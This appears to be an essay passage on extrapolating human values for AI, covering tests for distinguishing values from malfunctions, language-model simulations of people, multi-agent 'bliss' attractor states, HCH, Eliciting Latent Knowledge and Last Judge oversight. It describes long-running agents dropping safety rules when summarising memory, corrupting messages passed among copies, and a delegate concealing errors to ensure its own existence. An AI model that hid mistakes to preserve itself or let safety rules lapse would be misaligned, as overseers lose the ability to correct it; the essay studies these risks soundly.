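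A malfunction could also outlast its cause, as a patient's mania did after doctors turned off the current. By the age of 1,000, Nora might have friends, habits and a philosophy based on cheesecake, and these could sustain the desire after the repair. Something similar can happen to language models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which models traded stocks and had to maximise profits. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but they often strayed from it when they took over from weaker models that had already done so. After the repair, Nora would be taking over from someone who had loved cheesecake for centuries, and she would remember being that person.

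If emulations have experiences, these tests raise moral problems. A thousand reruns of a thousand years each would put copies of Nora through a million years of life, some of it in worlds chosen because they were unpleasant. The AI would also have to decide what to do with each copy afterwards.

### What it is worth to pass a test

Values can fail any of these tests and malfunctions can pass them, so a result can only change the odds that a desire is a value. If, hypothetically, values passed a certain test 90% of the time and malfunctions passed it 30% of the time, then among 100 strange desires that are values and 100 that are malfunctions, 90 values and 30 malfunctions would pass. Passing would therefore raise the odds that a desire is a value from even to 3 to 1.

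Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

odds after passing = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 1 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a desire that passes the test has a 75% chance of being a value. A failure would be more informative. Only 10 values fail, compared with 70 malfunctions, so a desire that fails has a 1 in 8 chance of being a value.

The starting odds matter as well. If only one in ten such desires were values, the odds before the test would be 1 to 9. A pass would raise them to 3 to 9, which is still only a 25% chance that the desire is a value.

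Now suppose the AI runs a second test with the same pass rates. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, it will pass 81 of the 90 remaining values and 9 of the 30 remaining malfunctions, raising the odds to 9 to 1. But if both tests miss the same malfunctions, all 30 will pass again. If the 90 values also pass again, the odds will stay at 3 to 1.

Shuffling the arguments and changing the company probably share a blind spot, because a fault that comes with age in every human brain would pass both. If all five tests overlapped completely, an AI that treated them as independent would multiply by 3 five times, get odds of 243 to 1, and be 99.6% sure that the cheesecake was a value when it should be 75% sure. In practice the overlap would probably be partial. If the second test passed 81 of the values and 20 of the malfunctions, the odds would be about 4 to 1.

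The AI could replace the invented figures with measured ones by deliberately giving some emulations a fault, such as the effects of a simulated dopamine agonist, and counting how often each test detected it. It could estimate how often real values pass by running the tests on changes of heart that hardly anyone would dispute, such as coming to love an adopted child. This would show how well the tests work on faults doctors already know about, but a fault that first appears at the age of 600 might behave quite differently.

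### Minds that stop changing

After 900 years of reflection, Nora might find that everything she believes and wants fits together, and see no reason to think any further. Stuart Armstrong argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that this kind of stability shows very little. Someone who is trying to make their morality consistent stops when they no longer feel any urge to revise it, so they judge whether it is finished only by the standards of the finished morality itself. The process starts from the person's original values, but the rule for stopping doesn't check whether any of them are left. Armstrong points out that a nasty result of coherent extrapolated volition would also be coherent, and would also leave no desire for further extrapolation.

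Armstrong adds that errors tend to make such a process settle too early. If Nora makes a mistake while revising her values and it leaves her dissatisfied, she keeps thinking and may correct it, but if she is contented, she stops and the mistake is permanent. He gives the example of someone who believes in both individual freedom and preserving human cultures. Reconciling the two is hard, but dropping one is very easy, and a dropped value is unlikely to come back. People can also become so attracted to an imagined future that they overwrite their objections to it.

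Even a small risk of this kind becomes large over a thousand years. If Nora had a 1% chance each decade of permanently dropping a value she should have kept, she would have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in that time. Caring only about cheesecake would also be very stable, since a person who wants one thing has no conflicting desires to resolve.

Armstrong thinks there are many possible stable end states. If so, random errors would send Nora to different ones in different reruns, and shuffling the arguments would expose the problem. But shuffling wouldn't expose it if one bad end state were much easier to reach than the others.

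One of his readers objected that dropping a value does not really make a morality consistent, because the result conflicts with the person's original values, and someone who noticed the conflict could repair it. The reply was that people are very vulnerable to certain kinds of seduction, and that the challenge is to define which changes are legitimate. Values can also fade without any conflict. A commenter gave the example of honouring one's ancestors, which most Westerners no longer value much. It was roughly consistent with their other values, but it was expensive and the ancestors did not enforce it.

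Another reader suggested a rule against resolving an inconsistency by simplifying one's morality. Armstrong had already proposed a similar requirement, that the result be about as complex as human values are now. This would reject a love of cheesecake that had replaced everything else. But another commenter noted that a person who gives up separate moral rules for different races also ends up with a simpler morality. The rule would reject that obvious improvement too.

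### How well AI models predict individual people

Until emulations exist, the nearest thing to a simulated Nora is a language model given information about her and told to answer as she would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built such simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, and filled in surveys. The researchers gave this material to a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the paper) and asked it to predict the person's answers to other questions.

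On the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, the model gave the same answer as the person 72.8% of the time. When it had only basic facts such as age, race and politics, the figure was 60.4%, hardly better than always choosing the sample's most common answer. The people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time when the researchers asked again two weeks later. An earlier version of the work became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a ratio, meaning that the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as well as the people did themselves.

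The simulations did much worse at predicting what people do when money is involved. In games where participants decided, for example, how much to share, the interviews and surveys did not make the predictions more accurate. The errors were about as large as if the model had guessed the average choice for everyone. The simulated players also came closer than the real ones to maximising their earnings.

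Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results from "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748 on average, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers correlated with the people's at only about 0.2. The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the outcomes, because their answers stayed too close to what the model would have said without the person's information.

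Peng and colleagues found that twins were too rational as well. They tended to know facts that the people they simulated did not. They also failed to show two well-known effects in which adding an option changes which of the other options people prefer. Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys reduced most of the distortions they measured, but not this one. This is a serious flaw when looking for malfunctions, because a simulation that leaves out people's everyday errors can hardly be trusted to include a rare one.

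None of this is a long forecast. Park and colleagues waited two weeks before asking their participants again, and a thousand years is about 26,000 times as long. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) comes closer by building personas from the earlier answers of people in a long-running Dutch survey and comparing them with the same people's later answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that surveys of this kind record how people's values and opinions change over years. These surveys could eventually show whether a model can predict such changes over a decade or two.

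Even excellent results over twenty years would not show what Nora would want at 900. Language models learn about people mostly from what people have written, and no one older than about 120 has written anything. A model simulating Nora at 900 could only extrapolate from ordinary lives or draw on novels about immortals.

### What language models do when they keep talking

Language models also have long-run behaviour of their own, which researchers can observe directly. The best-known example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic's report on how its model behaves. Anthropic had two copies of the model talk about whatever they liked, in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In at least 90% of them, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence, then to effusive gratitude. By the thirtieth turn, most were discussing cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words,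 strings of emoji (one transcript contains 2,725 spirals) or blank space that stood for silence.

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, one that conversations keep falling into, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. The model also reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests where it had a particular task or role, sometimes a harmful one. But when the copies were free to end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before they got to the emoji and the silence. The bliss therefore depended partly on a rule that kept them talking. An extrapolation that made Nora keep reflecting for centuries after she would have stopped could also give her desires that she would never have developed on her own.

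Anthropic then showed the transcripts to Claude Opus 4 and asked it to interpret them. It wrote that its experiences, if it had any at all, seemed joyous, and that the conversations served things it valued and ought to continue. This is close to the test of explaining a strange desire to an earlier copy, and the copy approved. Its approval would be stronger evidence if it had disapproved of other, equally strange endings.

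Nobody knows exactly why this happens. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions Scott Alexander's suggestion that each copy echoes the other's positive tendencies slightly more strongly. If each turn were 10% more enthusiastic than the last, enthusiasm would grow about 17-fold in 30 turns.

Ko and Geiping's own experiments resemble two of the tests for Nora. They had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When both debaters were copies of the same model, they settled into a way of talking characteristic of that model. They settled into a similar one when the researchers repeated some of the debates or told them to discuss the topic without taking sides. Models paired with a different model moved towards their partner's way of talking, some much further than others. It still isn't clear what it would mean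 to call any of these habits a value or a malfunction.

Later models don't all reach the blissful state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), copies of seven models talked to each other for 60 messages. Four models, from four companies, reached the state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. The other three, including Grok 4.3 and a smaller Claude model, mostly did not. After the conversations, the models were more likely to agree that truth and morality are relative and that nature is conscious. Most also handled harmful requests more safely, but a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on one model, so the spiritual content may not have been the reason.

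Even models from one company differ in what they discuss when copies of them talk to each other. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an outside summary of a later Anthropic system card, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4 and "performativity" for Opus 4.6. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that 55% of conversations between copies of the newer Claude Mythos Preview end with the copies repeatedly discussing their inability to conclude.

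A few experiments last longer than a conversation. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days on a platform built by their own company, Emergence AI. The inhabitants were language models with lasting memories, jobs and the power to vote on laws. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. All five began the same way, but the results ranged from stable government to the collapse of the entire population. Models also behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. Since there was only one town of each kind, some of the differences may be due to chance.

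Some changes in long runs have causes that would not affect Nora. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that work for long periods, describes how these systems shorten their records to save space. The shortening can delete safety rules they received at the start, because a rule that has not come up for a while looks irrelevant to the task. People forget things, but they don't periodically replace their memories with a summary.

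The blissful conversations also don't show what a human mind would do after centuries. A language model learns from text by millions of people and is then trained to be a helpful assistant, and a long conversation with its own copy may exaggerate the results of that training. Nora has memories of a single life, and her brain developed in a body that needed food and sleep. Claude Opus 4 reliably falls into bliss in these conversations, but that is not a good guide even to what Grok 4.3 does, and Grok 4.3 has far more in common with Claude than Nora does.

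## Replacing one long extrapolation with many short ones

An AI that ran these tests would simulate a thousand years of Nora's life before looking for faults. Some researchers would rather keep simulated people close to conditions in which human minds have worked before. One contributor to the discussion of *value drift threat models* argues that a rapid, permanent change of surroundings is enough to make someone's values drift, even if nobody touches their brain. On this view, drift starts when people extend their values to strange situations on some basis other than what they would endorse "from the comfort of familiar situations".

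### Emulations in a safe place

Wei Dai fears that people judge sensibly only in a small range of situations. To keep some people within that range, he suggests emulating a group of them together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, free from sudden changes and from manipulation by powerful outsiders. The AI's final goal would be whatever these idealised people would want once they had thought things through and their views had settled.

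Working this out directly would take far too much computing power, so Dai would also give the AI a hint that it can serve the goal by learning from actual people, whose behaviour and opinions are evidence of what the idealised group would conclude. The difference between evidence and goal matters if actual people go wrong. If a new technology left most of the population obsessed with cheesecake, an AI whose goal was to satisfy actual people would make them cheesecake, but Dai's AI could decide that the obsession was poor evidence of what the idealised group would want. It might eventually become powerful enough to work out that group's conclusions without relying on actual people.

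It would still have to notice when the evidence had become unreliable. Rohin Shah, who has also worked on learning people's biases from data, suggested that one warning sign would be if people in unprecedented situations started to contradict one another a lot. That sign would be missing in the case of the cheesecake lovers, because most of them agree.

Shah also doubted the approach because he would often trust people who are in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from afar. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that idealised people can choose to have an experience if they think it would improve their judgment. He saw the point of idealising people as giving them whatever experiences they think best for reaching correct views, without the limits that technology and competition impose on the rest of us. Shah had thought the safe environment was meant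 to keep corrupting experiences out, but he accepted that the people inside could have them when they were ready. He still noted that an idealised person would probably decline to be waterboarded, even if knowing what it was like mattered for decisions about real people.

Christiano agreed that idealisation can distort people in other ways. They might conclude that they were living in a simulation and behave differently because of it. If they were selfish, they might look after themselves and neglect the real people they were supposed to represent.

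The freedom to choose experiences also brings back the original problem of very long extrapolations. To judge a thousand-year life from the inside, someone in the safe environment would have to live one. Even if nobody chose to, the group could still deliberate for centuries, because Dai's proposal sets no limit on how long its views may take to settle. Pleasant surroundings would prevent the effects of isolation and manipulation, but not a fault that develops as a brain ages.

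### Indirect normativity

An early proposal of Christiano's has the same weakness in a purer form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for giving an AI a procedure that would identify the right goal, instead of the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a function that scores each possible world, w:

U(w) = how good the person would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

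The AI then takes the action that it expects to lead to the highest U.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the definition exact. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the scheme starts with a mathematical model of a single human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on what is good. U is whatever scoring function the brain comes up with. This defines U even if nobody runs the calculation, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ is definite though nobody can compute it exactly. The hope is that an AI could at least estimate U.

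Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

If the modelled brain became obsessed with cheesecake during its centuries of reflection, a world full of cheesecake would score highest by definition. One critic has objected that people might become twisted in their ideal environment in ways we cannot yet predict. We can recognize this as a failure without using the procedure to judge it, so we must mean something by "human values" other than whatever the procedure returns. The objection seems right to me as a criticism of the definition, but the procedure might still be the best available way to find out what people value.

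Christiano later said he preferred a different version because an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract calculation, and because the hypothetical people in it would be so unlike actual people that they might reach bad conclusions.

### People who consult copies of themselves

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a scheme for getting a great deal of thinking out of people who each think only briefly. Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* (2016) imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

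Suppose the person is Nora at 40. Each copy of her starts with the memories she has at that age, lasts for an hour and receives one written question, perhaps whether people should live for a thousand years. The copy can answer it herself or break it into smaller questions, such as what very old people regret and whether they could avoid boredom. Each smaller question goes to a new copy. The first copy reads the replies and writes an answer for whoever asked, and only that answer remains when her hour ends.

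If every copy asks ten questions and the process goes seven levels down, it uses about 11 million copies. Together they think for about 1,270 years, but none is ever more than an hour older than Nora. Unlike a thousand-year-old person, they don't have to manage a full memory, and they have no small tendencies that have grown for centuries.

Christiano's ideal version has no bottom level. A comment on his post describes how one might approximate it. A program first learns to predict the person's answers, and each further round of training adds a level that builds on the predictions from the level below. Since every level needs its own round, nobody could finish the infinite version.

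Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely, though he admitted it had plenty of problems. Its supporters hope, but do not claim to know, that hard questions will divide into pieces small enough for one copy to handle, so that the copies together would be like one person thinking for a long time. One sceptic saw no reason to expect the result to be even remotely similar to that.

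I think whether many short extrapolations can replace one long one depends on the question. Eleven million copies could probably check an enormous set of accounts by dividing up the pages. But nobody can learn the cello in an hour, and a copy who wanted to know what thirty years of playing does to a person could only consult other copies who had never played. HCH protects against the faults of old age by excluding old age, so it also excludes any value that people can reach only by living a long time. If cheesecake were such a value, the copies would probably never discover it.

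### Faults that travel in messages

Short-lived copies can also go wrong together. In an online discussion of designs like this, one participant sketched an argument for their safety resembling mathematical induction. Almost no page of text that a person might ordinarily come across would corrupt their values within an hour. If each step turns harmless pages into harmless pages, the whole process stays harmless however many steps it has.

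Another participant replied that the copies must pass information to one another to do the work of someone who thinks for years, and that this information can carry the drift. One copy might have a mistaken and corrupting philosophical epiphany and pass it on. For example, a copy of Nora might persuade herself that only a pleasure nobody ever tires of is worth wanting. The next copy is just as young and healthy, but she reads a well-written page by somebody who thinks as she does and is convinced. A few hundred pages later, the copies recommend cheesecake, even though each one started from Nora's brain at 40 and ran for no more than an hour.

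If the epiphany were a fluke, the AI could run the process many times with small random differences and go by the most common result. That would not help if Nora were prone to this particular mistake, or if her situation encouraged it. The objector pointed out that the copies' situation is strange. Each wakes up as a copy with one question to answer and an hour to live, which is unfamiliar even in a room with Nora's own furniture.

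The objector also doubted that the pages coming in would stay harmless. Writing a page that corrupts Nora might take only a model of her and a fairly crude search for the text that changes her most. The process's answers also influence the questions people ask next. Someone could submit a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to assemble a page that corrupts her. The participant who had sketched the argument found this last point the most serious, since the induction relied on the inputs being ordinary.

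Shorter messages would reduce the danger, because a copy who can answer only yes or no can do little to convert anybody. But she also couldn't explain a discovery, so the copies would lose much of their ability to build on one another's work.

### Choosing a successor day by day

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, describes a version of indirect normativity that proceeds in steps of about a day. It assumes people can get honest answers from an AI about what it expects to happen. Someone using this method, say Nora, looks at what would happen to various possible versions of herself over the next 24 hours and picks the one she would most like to decide for her, instead of judging the distant future herself. If she would have dinner if the AI locked her door but miss a meal if it left the door open, she would probably choose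 the Nora who has eaten. She could also choose someone else, for instance if she were about to die or thought another person wiser.

The report calls the chosen person H₁. The AI predicts whom H₁ would choose as H₂, then whom H₂ would choose, and continues until it reaches a final delegate, H_limit. It then chooses its present action by predicting which one H_limit would like best.

The AI does not need to know in detail what people will think in the distant future. It can keep people safe, acquire resources for them and wait for them to work out what they want. People would then do most of the reflecting in their real lives, which avoids some of the oddities of a simulated life.

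Small errors at each step could still send the chain off course. *Eliciting latent knowledge* compares the chain to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing buckets from hand to hand, and replies that ordinary life carries the same risk, because what people do today affects who they will be tomorrow. The reply is fair for a normal lifespan. But if Nora always chose her own next-day self, she would make more than 365,000 choices in a thousand years and end up as old as the cheesecake lovers. The chain avoids extreme age only if its members eventually hand over to younger people, as generations do now.

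Later delegates might also have a reason to conceal mistakes. Christiano has acknowledged that a delegate who grew wiser and saw that an earlier step was bad might not want to report it, because the AI could then steer towards a future in which that delegate never exists.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* also considers a person who watches a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant paperclip marketer and, five years later, devotes their life to making paperclips. Nobody looking back over the five years could find the point where things went wrong. But the person could just as easily have watched many other adverts, and in almost all of those futures they think devoting their life to paperclips is a bad idea. The AI can therefore treat the paperclip enthusiast as an outlier without understanding how the advert worked.

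The method fails when most of the futures are bad. In the report's example, a slight change in the air would gradually drive people mad, too slowly for anyone to notice. An AI that considered many possible atmospheres would then find that most of them led to madness. Yudkowsky's forecast has the same problem, because 80% of the future selves love cheesecake, so the typical future self does too.

To deal with this, the report suggests that how closely a situation resembles the conditions people are adapted to should override the average. By that rule, Nora at 60 would count for more than Nora at 900, even if nearly every version of her at 900 agreed. This seems a sensible precaution, and the AI could follow it without knowing what goes wrong in very old brains. But it would discount wisdom that comes only with great age as heavily as a malfunction.

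### How errors add up

Suppose a design divides a thousand years into 1,000 one-year steps, and call a step sound if it introduces no fault into the person's values. If each step has a chance p of being sound and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is p¹⁰⁰⁰. This is about 37% when p is 99.9%, and about 0.004%, or roughly 1 in 23,000, when p is 99%. For a designer to be 90% sure of the whole chain, each step's chance of introducing a fault could be no more than about 1 in 9,500.

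Shortening the steps does not help by itself. If a yearly step fails once in 1,000 times, daily steps must fail only about once in 365,000 times to be equally reliable over the same period.

These figures assume that every error is permanent. The table shows how much that matters, using invented rates.

| Errors per step | What happens to an error | Chance of being sound after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
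| 0.1% | It is permanent | 37% |
| 1% | It is permanent | 0.004% |
| 1% | A reviewer catches 90% of errors, and a second attempt succeeds | 37% |
| 1% | The same, but the reviewer shares the blind spot behind half the errors | 0.4% |
| 1% | It has a 10% chance of being put right each year | 91% |

Repairing errors makes the largest difference, because the chain can then succeed even if some steps go wrong. Ordinary people stay fairly sane for decades in much the same way, because friends point out their mistakes. But if one error in ten could never be repaired, the 91% would fall to about 37%. Armstrong warned about errors that leave a person contented, and these could easily be impossible to repair.

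Correlated errors can help or hurt. Suppose half of all people have a weakness that causes an error in 2% of steps, and the other half never make one. The average is still 1% per step, but about half of all chains now stay sound, because all the errors fall in the other half. An AI that could identify the people with the weakness could leave them out. But when the errors come from a flaw that everyone shares, reviewers tend to miss them, as in the fourth row. HCH is very vulnerable to this problem, because the copies of Nora who check her work share her flaws.

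The direction of the errors also matters. A thousand small errors of equal size in random directions partly cancel, and typically leave a person about 32 times as far from where they started as one error would. If the errors all point the same way, the person ends up 1,000 times as far away.

Any scheme that relies on stepwise approval has a serious weakness, which is that it can miss gradual change. Suppose Nora's liking for cheesecake grows by 1% a year from age 40. Each year, she looks one year ahead, sees a slightly keener version of herself, and has little reason to object. Every step could pass, however enormous the liking eventually became. Also comparing each later Nora with Nora at 40 would expose the growth, but Nora at 40 still couldn't tell whether it was a malfunction.

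### Learning an emulation from a living person

Cole Wyeth's 2025 proposal keeps the original person available for comparison. Nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail to copy it, so he proposes that a program gradually learn to imitate someone by predicting what they do.

A program can predict Nora without thinking as she does. Giving the odds of everything she might say is harder than being Nora and saying one thing. Yudkowsky has therefore warned that training might produce something cleverer than the person it imitates, which plays their part like an actress and could behave quite differently from that person in new situations. Wyeth proposes making prediction easier by giving the program recordings of the person's brain activity. If the recordings were fully up to date, the program could read off decisions Nora had already made. The trainers would therefore use older recordings as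 training went on, so that the program had to reproduce more of her thinking. Wyeth would also start with an untrained network, so that the imitation would probably not begin much cleverer than Nora.

Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is limiting the program's task to predicting Nora's actions. If the program also has to predict her surroundings, it has to learn to model more than Nora, and he does not know how hard it would be to build an environment that prevents this.

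Wyeth expects that, without deliberate countermeasures, even a successful emulation would drift away from the woman it copied if it were made once and then left to run. It would need to continue studying her just to keep understanding her goals. He suspects that their aims would usually diverge eventually, leaving an emulation that still cared about her a little, or perhaps something worse. One of his readers expected a fast emulation to diverge quickly, partly because ordinary conversation would bore it. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse how their values change, but the reader attributed most of that endorsement to people valuing whatever they currently value.

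Regularly comparing the emulation with the living Nora could catch some of this drift. If it developed a passion for cheesecake that she did not share, its makers could retrain it. But this would erase growth along with faults, and an emulation corrected every month would never be more than a month ahead of her. Even a short lead can be useful. Wyeth suggests that running an emulation for as little as twenty seconds might give warning of a step in reasoning that the original person would soon regret. After Nora's death, however, there would be nobody to compare her emulation with.

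Dai objected that an emulation might lack the ability or inclination to make the philosophical progress needed to turn a person's confused feelings into definite preferences. He also doubted that the imitation would stay accurate under distributional shift. Wyeth answered that methods for handling new conditions are improving quickly. He is also trying to stop AI from killing everyone, which does not require every emulation to work out exactly what it ought to want, something many people never do.

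A copy that stays close to Nora may be good enough for that purpose, but it would not show what she would value at 1,000. Wyeth suspects that a person's values may be about as complex as their whole mind, so finding them exactly more or less requires running the mind. If he is right, no series of briefly run copies can replace the thousand-year-old Nora, and an AI that refuses to run her for that long will have to act without knowing what she would have wanted.

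## What an AI should do when it cannot tell

An AI may never find out whether the love of cheesecake forecast for Nora's distant future is a value or a malfunction, but it still has to decide what to do about cheesecake today. It could encourage her to fill her life with it, make sure she can have it later if she wants it, or disregard the forecast. Yudkowsky advised against using such a forecast as a reason to promote cheesecake, but thought the AI should probably stop people from destroying it.

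### Why "don't" should carry further than "do"

The general rule behind this advice is that distance (how hard a desire is to explain to the person now) and spread (how unpredictable it is) should weaken every message from a future self, but should weaken requests ("do this") much faster than warnings ("don't do that"). Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose for illustration that each unit of distance halves the force of a request and reduces the force of a warning by a tenth. After ten units, a request would keep about 0.1% of its force and a warning about 35%. Nora's future selves would then have little power to make her do anything she didn't understand, though they could still stop her from doing something she would regret.

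The rule makes sense because most warnings leave people far more choice than most requests. If the AI stops people from destroying cheesecake, they can still eat it, ignore it or go to concerts. If it fills their lives with cheesecake, they lose nearly every other way to live. If the desire turns out to be a malfunction, people will have lost very little from the ban but a great deal from the cheesecake diet. Yudkowsky would therefore require more agreement among people's extrapolated selves to steer humanity into a narrow kind of future than to steer it away from one.

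An AI should judge an instruction by how much choice it leaves people, which the wording can hide. "Don't use farmland for anything except dairy cows" sounds like a warning, but it would control most of what people grow and eat. An AI that relied on the word "don't" would give this instruction far too much weight.

The ban on destroying cheesecake also shouldn't be taken literally, since eating a cheesecake destroys it. The AI should presumably protect people's ability to have cheesecake later, which depends more on the recipe and ingredients than on any particular cake. A similar forecast about a species or a language would justify stronger protection, because nobody could recreate one that was lost.

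### Stopping instead of guessing

Sometimes an extrapolation gives no clear result. Spread and muddle (self-contradiction) both add to what Yudkowsky calls chaos. He thinks a young AI that meets too much chaos should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown, rather than guess. People would then know they had no answer, whereas they might mistake a guess for one. If the future depends on decisions humanity has yet to make, the AI should keep the options open and wait.

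An AI can still help someone whose wishes conflict. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking of the toppings fits those choices. The AI could let the person pick the topping and focus mainly on making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

The cheesecake forecast is orderly enough that an AI that stopped only when a forecast was chaotic would continue. To stop in this case, the AI would also have to treat extreme distance as a reason to stop.

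Yudkowsky says he can imagine turning the world over to a volition nobody understands, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so. People take medicines they don't understand because they know why they trust the doctor. Nora at 40 might similarly trust her future selves about cheesecake if they had given her much surprising advice that turned out well. Even that record would not be conclusive, because a fault that affected only their feelings about sweet food would leave the rest of their advice sound.

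### Two probabilities and three choices

The chance that the future selves will want cheesecake can be higher than the chance that they will both want it and hold it as a value. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they will want it and, if they do, a 50% chance that the desire is one of their values. The chance that both are true is then 80% × 50%, or 40%.

Now give each choice a score in invented units. Ignoring the forecast scores 0. Promoting cheesecake gains 100 if it is a value and loses 50 if it isn't, because people will have filled their lives with it for nothing. Preserving the option costs 2 in either case, for keeping the recipe and the cows, and gains 60 if cheesecake is a value. The gain is smaller than 100 because people will have gone without while they waited. The expected scores are then:

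promote = 100P − 50(1 − P) = 150P − 50

preserve = 60P − 2

ignore = 0

| Chance they will want it (p) | Chance the wish is a value (q) | Both (P) | Promote | Preserve | Ignore | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 58 | 41 | 0 | Promote |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 10 | 22 | 0 | Preserve |
| 20% | 90% | 18% | −23 | 9 | 0 | Preserve |
| 80% | 2% | 1.6% | −48 | −1 | 0 | Ignore |

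Ignoring the wish is best when P is below about 3%, preserving the option is best between about 3% and 53%, and promoting the wish is best above that. With p at 80%, the AI should preserve the option if q is between about 4% and 67%. On these figures, Yudkowsky's advice is therefore right for someone who has very little idea whether the wish is a value. An AI that overlooked q would in effect set it at 100%. It would then calculate 70 for promoting and 46 for preserving, so it would start giving out cheesecake.

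The result depends heavily on the stakes, and the future selves attach a huge value to cheesecake. If the AI accepts that value and raises the gains from 100 to 10,000 and from 60 to 6,000, promoting becomes the best choice whenever P is above 1.2%. Even in the last row of the table, where the wish is almost certainly a malfunction, promoting would score about 111 and preserving 94.

A plain expected-value calculation gives no protection against a desire whose claimed importance is large enough. If a fault created the desire, it may also have made it seem enormously important, so the future selves' own estimate is poor evidence. The AI could limit the weight it gives to any desire that nobody can explain. Yudkowsky's rule has a similar effect because it gives less weight to distant requests, however intense they are, but someone still has to decide how strict to be.

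### Looking before the AI acts

The programmers could also inspect the AI's plans before letting it carry them out. Arbital illustrates the difficulty with its ancient Greeks, who this time build an extrapolating AI instead of ordering glorious deaths in battle. If they see that nobody dies gloriously in the future it plans, they will be horrified and may override it. That would impose their own values on the future, which extrapolation was supposed to prevent. If they refuse to look, to avoid interfering, nobody will notice a mistake in their design, and the AI may turn their world into paperclips.

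Arbital describes a trade-off between safety and moral hazard, the temptation for people who control the AI to use it for their own ends. If the programmers can see more of the simulated future, they can correct more errors, but they can also more easily replace everyone else's wishes with their own. Looking is also dangerous, because the simulated future might contain things that hijack the mind of anyone who sees them.

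One compromise is to let a single person look at the result of the extrapolation and answer only 1, for proceed, or 0, for stop. If the answer is 0, the programmers must learn nothing else, and Arbital suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off in that case. Yudkowsky calls this person a Last Judge and would want somebody tolerant and broad-minded, but he was not sure that a finished design would need one. His general rule was to trust nothing until he saw that it worked better than he did, so he wanted evidence that the AI was better than its programmers at checking whether an AI works sensibly.

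A judge would easily recognise a world of paperclips as a failure. But Yudkowsky is certain that something in even a very good future would horrify people today. He describes a judge who sees weeping parents who have lost their infants, reads wise-sounding philosophical arguments for why this was right, and might not know whether to shut the AI down. The desire for cheesecake poses a similar problem, because the judge is a present-day person who understands it no better than the programmers do. A judge who stopped everything incomprehensible would also stop a future wiser than ours.

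A judge who can answer only 1 or 0 has little power to impose personal wishes, unless the programmers revise their design and try again after every 0. In that case, the judge can keep refusing until a future they like turns up. Repeated attempts also make the check less reliable. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen tries at defining extrapolated volition, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose only 5% of designs are sound, every sound one passes, and the judge catches 90% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 50 sound ones and 95 flawed ones would pass, so about two thirds of those approved would be flawed.

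Arbital also proposes a check in which no living person sees the output. It guards against the possibility that most of humanity, when extrapolated, would happily mistreat others. The AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, and lets these extrapolated contributors accept or reject the result but not change it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of them that would ignore other people's welfare if given the power. If the extrapolated contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down safely.

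This removes much of the temptation, but it would probably allow the cheesecake, because the contributors' extrapolated selves may have come to love it for the same reason as everyone else.

### The cost of caution

A rule that discounts whatever present-day people can't understand will also discount some moral progress. If a hunter-gatherer's extrapolated self wanted his people to found a university, the AI would give that wish almost no weight, just as it would a wish for endless cheesecake.

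Progress fares better when it means stopping a practice. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation will reveal which of today's normal practices may one day seem as terrible as slavery does now. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Under his rule, such warnings would keep much of their force even when they came from extrapolating far into the future.

But malfunctions can produce warnings too. A brain that has run for 900 years might develop a horror of music as easily as a craving for cheesecake. The AI would mostly disregard the craving, but it might take the horror seriously enough to close concert halls. One such restriction might do limited harm, but a few hundred could leave people with little to enjoy.

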